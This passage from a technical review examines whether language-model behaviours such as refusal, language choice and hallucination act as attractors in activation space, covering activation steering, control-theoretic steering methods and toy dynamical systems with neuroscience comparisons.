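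Both real activations and synthetic ones drawn at random with the same mean and covariance lay in such basins. When the circle passed through two activations, a peak in speed separated them if they were real, but two synthetic activations usually shared a basin. The height of this peak distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.996.

A dip in speed isn't enough to show an attractor, because the measure is relative. The function y = 2x + tanh(5x) stretches distances sevenfold at 0 and about twofold near −1 and 1. Its speed profile has two basins, even though neighbouring points move apart everywhere. A layer that sharply separates two categories could produce the same profile in a single step, without any state returning to an attractor.

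Finlayson and colleagues found better evidence of error correction by following synthetic activations through many layers. Real activations grow moderately in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones often shrink at first. In later layers, the synthetic ones begin to grow at about the normal rate, which suggests that the model moves them towards regions where real activations lie. But a normal growth rate doesn't show that the model has recovered any particular meaning. Many of these experiments also removed all the context except a marker for the start of the text, so attention had little context to use.

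### Moving one token into the refusal basin

Finlayson and colleagues then examined refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using a difference in means as the refusal direction. They mapped how much the layers stretched the space around each token of the model's answers. One answer explained why the sky is blue, and another refused to answer a question about poisoning someone. Many of the maps had two basins along the refusal direction. In the helpful answer, the activations lay in a deep basin on the compliance side, often with a shallower one on the refusal side, and in the refusal the two sides were reversed.

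Next, they steered the model by moving the activation of the first token of its answer to the harmless question to the point of lowest speed on the refusal side. The model refused to answer. The activations of later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basins, although the researchers had not steered them.

Arditi and colleagues added their vector at every token, so they could not tell whether refusal would continue after the push stopped. Here the push was stronger but applied to only one token, and refusal continued afterward. The paper shows this on example requests and gives no success rate. Measuring how reliable the effect is would require testing many harmless requests and comparing the results with those from random pushes of the same size.

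The researchers measured success rates when steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins, and the researchers reasoned that a constant vector might fall short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it. The one-number switch shows how overshooting can make steering fail. From −1, a push of 2 moves the state exactly to the other attractor at 1, but a push of 2.8 moves it to 1.8. The next step then takes it to −0.22, and from there it returns to −1.

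Their adaptive method sets the steering strength separately for each activation, so that the activation lands at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was still clearly not Chinese.

| Choice of steering strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned constant vector | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Constant vector, tuned on Wikipedia | 11.2% | 8.2% |
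| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement came from tuning the constant vector. The adaptive method then closed about a tenth of the remaining gap on Wikipedia and over a third on other web text, without tuning on those texts. So the basins contain useful information about how far to push. But this test covers only the next token, and a curved static map of the activation space could supply the same information without a rule for how activations change over time.

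### Hallucination as commitment to a trajectory

Another way to test for attractors is to start from one prompt that leads to two different outcomes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, April 2026) sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts. For 27 of the prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions. For example, it sometimes named Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar and sometimes Yangon.

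Akarlar copied the last token's activation between correct and hallucinated runs, just after the first generated token. The experiment used eight prompts with three trials each, so every percentage comes from 24 trials. At the most effective layers, a hallucinated activation turned a correct run into a hallucination in 87.5 per cent of trials, while a correct activation corrected a hallucinated run in only 33.3 per cent. Averaged over all 28 layers, the rates were 68.5 and 16.0 per cent. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and difficult to leave.

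The study gives a baseline for how often wrong runs recover, but it lacks a much-needed one for how often correct runs go wrong after an irrelevant disturbance. When Akarlar sampled prompts again without copying any activations, only 10.4 per cent of the answers were correct. The other 89.6 per cent were hallucinations or fitted neither category. If copying an activation merely disrupted the run, so that the model drew a new answer that was right one time in ten, correct runs would go wrong 90 per cent of the time and wrong runs would recover 10 per cent of the time, with no attractor involved.

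Akarlar also reports that recovery requires a sustained intervention. At layer 20, copying activations for one step rescued 12.5 per cent of runs, and copying them for four steps rescued 33.3 per cent. But other parts of the paper give rates of 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 per cent for the one-step version at the same layer, so the improvement is no larger than the variation between repeats of the one-step version.

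A simpler explanation for why recovery is difficult is that the model has already written "Yangon". Copying an activation doesn't remove that word, and every later token can attend to it. Akarlar acknowledges that the first different token changes the input to all later steps. The same explanation may apply to a failed steering experiment in the paper, in which a hallucination signal returned within two or three steps of being removed, since the model could rebuild it from the prompt and the words already written.

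### When the written text keeps the behaviour going

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, tested this explanation. Steering made Qwen3-4B switch from English to Chinese, and the model usually kept writing Chinese after the steering stopped. Liu attributes this apparent second attractor to the generated text rather than to a held internal state. Without steering, the model continued in Chinese for 11 of 12 prompts when given an opening already written in Chinese, and for none with its ordinary opening.

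The same explanation could apply to the refusal experiment by Finlayson and colleagues. Steering the first token probably changes the first word to one that usually begins a refusal, and later activations would then lie in the refusal basins because the model is processing a refusal. *First Token Matters* found that forcing reasoning models to begin with "Safety" reduced harmful answers about as much as steering the first token did.

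To separate the two explanations, a researcher could steer the model at the first token of its answers to many harmless requests and save, say, the first five tokens of each answer. One copy of the model would continue each answer using the keys and values that the steering altered. Another would first process the same five tokens without steering. If both copies refuse equally often, the words are enough to explain the persistence. If the first copy refuses more often, the altered activations also contribute.

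This resembles a test that Kelly considers especially strong, which compares two runs that reach the same behaviour by different routes. The text determines the activations, so the route can matter only if steering has left altered keys and values behind.

Persistence through text is still a kind of dynamics, because the model and its growing text form a system that can settle into a pattern. Kelly allows for this and suggests that the whole generation loop may be the relevant system. But the explanation affects which intervention is needed. If a mistaken refusal persists because the apology is still in the text, deleting the apology should end the refusal without a steering vector.

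### How much of a switch is chance

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, studied the generation loop by feeding GPT-4o mini's output back to it for 30 steps. At a chosen step, Kaplanski inserted 5 to 400 tokens of extra text in the main runs, and up to 3,000 in runs that kept the full history. Kaplanski then clustered the final texts and treated the clusters as candidate basins.

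About 40 inserted tokens were enough for half of the runs to end in a different group from a matched run without the insertion. However, 35 per cent of matched pairs ended in different groups when neither run had an insertion, because of random sampling alone. A researcher who omitted this control would attribute much of that random variation to the insertion.

The lasting effect was smaller and depended on how much text the loop retained. When the model received only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved 36 per cent of runs out of their original group and kept them out until the end. When it received the full text, 400 tokens did this in about half of the runs, and 1,500 tokens did it in 75 to 80 per cent. The apparent depth of a basin therefore depends partly on how much earlier text the software passes to the model.

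One apparent sign of unequal basins mostly disappeared when the runs were continued for longer. With the full history, about 51 per cent of runs stayed in the specific group they had entered after an insertion of 1,500 tokens, but only 32 per cent did so after 2,000. About half of the drop that Kaplanski analysed arose because the first measurement came while the inserted text still dominated the sample. Running the loop for another 50 steps shrank the drop from 14 percentage points to 4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. A test of refusal likewise needs matched runs without a push, a first measurement after the model has written its own text, and enough further steps for temporary effects to fade.

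### Steering as feedback control

A rule for how perturbations spread also helps in choosing them. Control theory studies how to choose inputs that bring a system to a target and keep it there. Two recent methods apply it to steering, treating the model's layers as time steps.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, start from the difference in means r(k) between desired and undesired examples at layer k. They treat r(k) as an error to reduce. Ordinary steering adds

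u(k) = K_p r(k),

which engineers call proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the error. The error then changes roughly as

r(k+1) = A(k)[r(k) − u(k)] + w(k),

where A(k) describes how the layer transforms a small change and w(k) is a disturbance. Suppose r is a single number, A = 1, w = 0.2 and K_p = 0.5. Each layer halves the error but adds 0.2, so the error settles at 0.4 and never reaches zero.

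Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

The integral term adds up past errors, so the correction keeps growing until the error is gone. In the example, with K_i = 0.1 and a starting error of 1, the error falls below zero after six layers, reaches about −0.09 and then returns to zero. The derivative term reduces this overshoot by weakening the correction while the error is falling.

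Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.17 per cent to 1.20 per cent with a constant difference-in-means vector and to 0.51 per cent with PID steering. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 5.80 per cent to 1.82 per cent with the constant vector and to 0.72 per cent with PID steering. Much of the improvement over the constant vector came from recomputing the vectors at each layer after steering the earlier ones. Without the extra terms, this reduced the share to 0.68 per cent in Gemma and 1.21 per cent in Llama. The method also made an image generator's pictures more strongly "cyberpunk" at medium strengths, but preserved slightly less of the prompt's content.

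General ability fell only slightly. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose from 13.98 to 15.22 for Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 for Llama. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 points for Llama.

Despite its name, the controller doesn't respond to what happens in an individual answer. Nguyen and colleagues compute the errors in advance from average activations, so the model receives the same vectors whatever the prompt. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore describes the controller as effectively open-loop, meaning that it steers without checking the result.

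### Planning a push through the layers

Skifstad and colleagues use the model's own layers to predict where a push will lead. They approximate each layer by a linear rule,

δ(k+1) ≈ A_k δ(k) + u(k),

where δ(k) is the activation's distance from a target and A_k is the layer's Jacobian. They then choose the pushes that minimise

J = Σ_k [δ(k)ᵀQ_k δ(k) + u(k)ᵀR_k u(k)].

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large pushes, with the matrices Q and R setting the balance. This is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool for guiding machines. Solving it backwards from the last layer gives a matrix K_k for each layer.

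A one-number example shows the benefit of planning. Suppose the distance is 1, two layers remain, and neither changes the distance by itself. The total penalty is the sum of the squares of each push and the final distance. The best plan is two pushes of 1/3, which leave a distance of 1/3 and give a total penalty of 1/3. Waiting until the last layer and making one push of 1/2 gives a total penalty of 1/2.

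For steering, the push is

u(k) = (β_k − v_k·z(k)) K_k v_k,

where z(k) is the current activation, v_k is a unit difference in means and β_k is the desired projection onto it. The controller measures the projection at every layer and pushes less as it approaches the target. Since K_k and v_k are both fixed, K_k v_k is one fixed vector per layer, and only its strength responds to the prompt.

The table shows some of their toxicity results. The perplexity here is a second model's score for the generated text.

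| Model | Steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Constant vector | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | PID | 0.86% | 8.20 | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Linear-quadratic | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 3.26% | 8.30 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Constant vector | 0.16% | 10.81 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | PID | 3.52% | 8.99 | 78.5% |
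| Qwen2.5 14B | Linear-quadratic | 0.12% | 9.01 | 78.5% |

In Qwen, the constant vector reduced toxicity almost as much as the linear-quadratic method but lowered the MMLU score by 18 points, so the main benefit of planning was a smaller loss in MMLU performance. In Gemma, planning reduced toxicity further but gave the highest perplexity of any method tested. PID steering had no benefit in Qwen. Baseline results also vary greatly between studies. Methods called activation addition left 5.57 per cent of Llama 3 8B's continuations toxic in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues and 0.56 per cent in these tests.

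Skifstad and colleagues scored models on TruthfulQA by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Qwen2.5 14B's score rose from 53.2 to 55.9 with a constant vector and to 76.3 with the linear-quadratic method. This time the method lowered the model's MMLU score by 7 points. It also requires careful tuning, and computing the Jacobians takes a lot of memory.

Some of the gain comes from checking the activation, not from modelling the layers. Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that measures the projection as the model runs but doesn't use the Jacobians. In Qwen2.5 32B, it reduced toxic continuations from 3.72 to 0.28 per cent. The linear-quadratic method reduced them to 0.22 per cent, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Modelling the layers did improve truthfulness, where the linear-quadratic method scored 84.7 and the PID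 controller 78.5.

The method computes each layer's matrix once and reuses it for every prompt, which works only if the layer responds similarly across prompts. To check this, Skifstad and colleagues compared the strongest directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in middle layers.

This can be consistent with the basins that Finlayson and colleagues found, because the similarity score ignores overall scale. A layer that responded identically everywhere would have no peaks in speed, but a score of 1 doesn't require identical responses. If a Jacobian kept the same directions but became seven times as large at a boundary, the speed would rise sevenfold and the score would still be 1. A linear plan can therefore work well within one basin but give the wrong size of push for crossing into another.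 To steer across a boundary, a researcher would have to recompute the Jacobians along the way.

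## Comparing the descriptions on a small worked example

Recomputing Jacobians along a path is a lot of work and only worthwhile if simpler descriptions fail. Three invented systems, small enough to work out by hand, show the different ways they fail. Each system can refuse or comply, and its state moves in steps without noise.

### System A: a direction that stops working

The state of System A is a pair of numbers. At every step it shrinks to 0.9 of its length and turns by 30 degrees:

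x_1(t+1) = 0.78x_1(t) − 0.45x_2(t) and x_2(t+1) = 0.45x_1(t) + 0.78x_2(t).

Refusal starts at (1, 0) and compliance at (−1, 0), so a probe trained at step 0 reads the first axis. The table shows the values for refusal, and those for compliance are the same with opposite signs.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.53 |
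| Second axis | 0 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |

The probe is useless at step 3 and gives the wrong answer afterwards. Yet the two behaviours are still 1.46 apart at step 3 and 1.06 apart at step 6, and a probe that turned with the state would separate them every time. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) notes that rotating a set of activations or scaling it uniformly leaves decoding accuracy unchanged, and a step of System A does exactly that. (If the activations also contained noise that did not shrink, accuracy would eventually fall.)

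Although the step-0 probe fails, another fixed direction works from step 0 to step 5. A direction at 75 degrees to the first axis gives refusal readings of 0.26, 0.64, 0.78, 0.70, 0.46 and 0.15 at those steps, all with the right sign. A researcher could find it by training one probe on all six steps together. However, any direction that works at step 0 must fail at step 6, because refusal is then exactly opposite its starting point.

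Even with readings on both axes, a researcher needs to know the step to tell refusal from compliance. A state at (−0.53, 0) could be a refusal at step 6, or compliance at step 0 with a starting strength of 0.53 instead of 1.

Steering along the first axis is just as misleading. A push of 1 at step 3 raises the reading by 1 immediately but doesn't change it at step 6, because by then the push has turned onto the second axis. A push of 1 along the second axis at step 3 has no immediate effect on the reading but lowers it by 0.73 at step 6. *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* makes a similar argument about brains. It fits a recurrent network to large-scale recordings and separates the dimensions that encode stimuli, choices and movements from the rest, which can still influence the decision.

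### System B: a moving state with a fixed direction

System B also has two numbers, but each shrinks separately:

x_1(t+1) = 0.9x_1(t) and x_2(t+1) = 0.5x_2(t).

Refusal starts at (1, 1) and compliance at (−1, −1). Refusal then follows a curved trajectory through (0.9, 0.5), (0.81, 0.25) and (0.73, 0.13). The difference in means also turns, from 45 degrees at step 0 to about 10 degrees at step 3. But the first axis and the original difference in means both separate the behaviours at every step. So neither a curved trajectory nor a changing difference in means is a reason to give up a fixed direction.

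*Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing* (Parthasarathy, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reports a comparable result in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Distractors changed the population's code for a remembered item, but a fixed subspace of a few dimensions still contained the memory.

In System B, the next value on the first axis is always 0.9 times the present one, so that axis is also enough for forecasting and is a complete state. It is not a complete state in System A, where refusal and compliance are both at 0 on that axis at step 3 but at −0.33 and 0.33 at step 4.

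### System C: one direction and a boundary

System C is the one-number switch from the first section, written slightly differently:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(x(t) − x(t)³).

Refusal rests at 1 and compliance at −1. One direction contains the whole state, so adding directions can't help.

If a push moves the state from 1 to 0.1, the state climbs back through 0.15, 0.22 and 0.33 and passes 0.9 on the seventh step. If the push is only 0.2 larger and moves the state to −0.1, the same numbers follow with a minus sign and the system ends up complying.

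A threshold at zero would predict both outcomes without a rule, but undisturbed recordings aren't enough to locate it, because any value between −1 and 1 separates them perfectly. The halfway point is correct here only because the system is symmetrical. With the steady input of 0.1 from the previous section, the halfway point is 0.10, while the true boundary is −0.21. A push to 0 would then end in refusal, although the halfway threshold predicts compliance.

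Genkin and colleagues found a real case of this kind in premotor cortex. Their single decision variable moves down a slope towards the correct choice but has to cross a barrier to reach the wrong one. They also tested whether the stimulus changed the rule or the readout by fitting each neuron twice, once with a separate tuning curve for each stimulus condition and once with the same curve for all conditions. The rule could vary in both fits. Using the same curve made the fit only slightly worse, and the difference was within the range they saw in simulated data where each neuron's curve was the same in every condition. A researcher could compare prompts in the same way before giving each context its own refusal direction.

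Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, tested fitted rules on a simulated system much like System C. Each push set a hidden variable to a chosen value. Even with pushes in the training data, a linear rule merged the two resting states into one, while a non-linear rule recovered both. The non-linear rule needed the pushes, as its accuracy on the hidden state rose from near chance with none to near the maximum with about 600. Varying the size of the pushes helped more than varying their timing. One possible reason is that, in a system like System C, no number of single pushes of 0.5 from rest would reveal the boundary.

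### What decoding can't tell apart

For System A, a researcher could use a separate direction at every step or fit the full rule. Decoding can't decide between them. To see why, imagine a copy of System A in which nothing carries over from one step to the next. A timetable writes each state afresh:

x(t) = s · 0.9^t (cos 30t, sin 30t),

where the angles are in degrees and s is 1 for refusal and −1 for compliance. Every activation is the same as in System A, so any probe, however flexible, gets the same score on both.

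Forecasting is a stricter test than decoding. Suppose two refusals start with strengths 1 and 2 and swap strengths at every step, while continuing to shrink and turn. Each step still contains the same set of activations as it would without the swaps, so decoding scores don't change, but the rule now predicts the wrong length for both states. Even with perfect forecasts, we can't distinguish System A from its timetable copy, or a fading memory from a fading input.

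A push can distinguish System A from the copy. Adding 1 to the first axis at step 3 leaves 0.73 on the second axis at step 6 in System A, but in the copy the effect of the push is gone by step 4. In a language model, the text could serve as the timetable.

Artificial networks show the same ambiguity. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes networks that use different mechanisms to ignore irrelevant evidence. Their average trajectories and choices looked alike, but single pulses of evidence revealed some of the differences in mechanism. In some networks, context changed a pulse's effect on the choice axis immediately, while in others the change developed gradually.

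### Good forecasts that get a push wrong

A researcher who records only the first axis of System A can still forecast it perfectly from its last two values:

y(t+1) = 1.56y(t) − 0.81y(t−1).

At step 3 the formula gives 1.56 × 0 − 0.81 × 0.41, or −0.33, which is correct. But if the researcher adds 1 to the reading at step 3, the formula predicts a rise of 1.26 in the reading at step 6, while the true change is zero. In undisturbed data, a change in the first axis always comes with a particular change in the second. Adding 1 to the reading breaks that link, which the formula cannot represent.

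More complicated models make this kind of mistake too. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose true wiring was known. An unconstrained model largely missed the input from one group of neurons to another and used internal memory in the second group instead. When the researchers pushed the system into a saturated state, this model's response oscillated when it shouldn't have and decayed at the wrong rate. A model that also received a map of which neurons could connect, but not how strongly, stayed close to the true response.

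In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up their input over time, one a line attractor and the other a chain that passes the signal along. They fitted a five-dimensional linear model to recordings from 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit. Both fits were excellent, and both models appeared to be line attractors. In each model, the slowest pattern of activity lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest, although earlier studies had treated a factor of two as sufficient evidence. Qian and colleagues conclude that researchers need to perturb a circuit directly to confirm an attractor.

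Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, perturbed language models, treating layers as time steps. Their measure can also be calculated for System A. A single push of 1 along the first axis at step 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 changes the reading at step 6 by −0.53, −0.51, −0.33, 0, 0.41, 0.78 or 1 respectively. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured this kind of profile in the GPT-2 family by pushing the last token's activation at each layer along directions for properties such as toxicity, then tried to predict it with a linear rule in 32 dimensions. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured profiles was about 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large.

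This is good evidence that 32 dimensions can carry the effect of a small push, but weaker evidence for a general rule of behaviour. The matrices come from the model's Jacobians and depend on the prompt, and a sufficiently small push has a nearly linear effect in any smooth system, including System C. The outcome was also measured as a projection at the last layer, not from the text the model wrote.

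### An order for trying the descriptions

The table orders the descriptions by the strength of their claims. The counts are for activations with 4,096 entries and a ten-turn conversation, and they exclude thresholds and inputs.

| Description | Fitted numbers | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 4,096 | It decodes the behaviour on new prompts |
| Five directions | 20,480 | They decode new prompts on which one direction fails at the same turn |
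| A direction for each turn | 40,960 | They decode new conversations better than one direction trained on all turns |
| One direction with a cubic rule | 4,100 | It forecasts the reading and predicts which pushes will last |
| Full linear model in ten dimensions | 41,060 | It forecasts better than the reading alone and predicts the later effect of pushes along other directions |

The number of fitted parameters doesn't rise steadily. A cubic rule needs only four more than one direction, so it is worth trying before several directions if the question is whether a behaviour will persist. The full linear model needs almost the same number as ten separate directions. In System A, the rule needs fewer parameters than a list of directions, because it uses only an angle and a rate of shrinking, while the list needs a direction for each of the seven steps and doesn't predict the eighth.

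Extra parameters matter most when two descriptions score about the same. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) generated data from known models and checked whether the best-fitting candidate model was the true source. Allowing more adjustment of the candidates' features improved their predictions but made the true source harder to identify.

For decoding, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a simple check on a probe's flexibility. The researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, refitted the probe with the same settings, and tested it on data with the correct labels. If a refusal probe still did well on this test, its score would not show that the activations contained refusal.

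For forecasting, *Probabilistic Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for Robust Discovery of Latent Neural Dynamics* (2024) scores predictions k steps ahead with

R_k² = 1 − Σ‖y(t+k) − ŷ(t+k)‖² / Σ‖y(t+k) − ȳ‖²,

where ŷ is the forecast and ȳ is the trajectory's average. A score of zero is no better than always predicting the average. The researcher should freeze the rule before testing it and let it run for all k steps without correction. Tolle and colleagues found that forecasts of this kind closely tracked how well a model had recovered the hidden state, while reconstruction scores stayed near the maximum even when recovery failed. In recordings from one epilepsy patient, their linear and non-linear rules reconstructed responses to stimulation at familiar sites equally well, but the non-linear rule forecast them better. At a site left out of training, the forecasts had correlations of 0.71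 for the non-linear rule and 0.37 for the linear one, although that site was only 3.5 millimetres from a familiar one.

New prompts can also distinguish a list of directions from a rule. Suppose some prompts in System A start the process three steps late. Each direction in the list is then at right angles to the state it should read, so it reads zero, while the rule still predicts the next state correctly. This favours the rule as a description. However, a timetable that started three steps late would produce the same activations, so the researcher still has to push the state to find out whether it affects later states.
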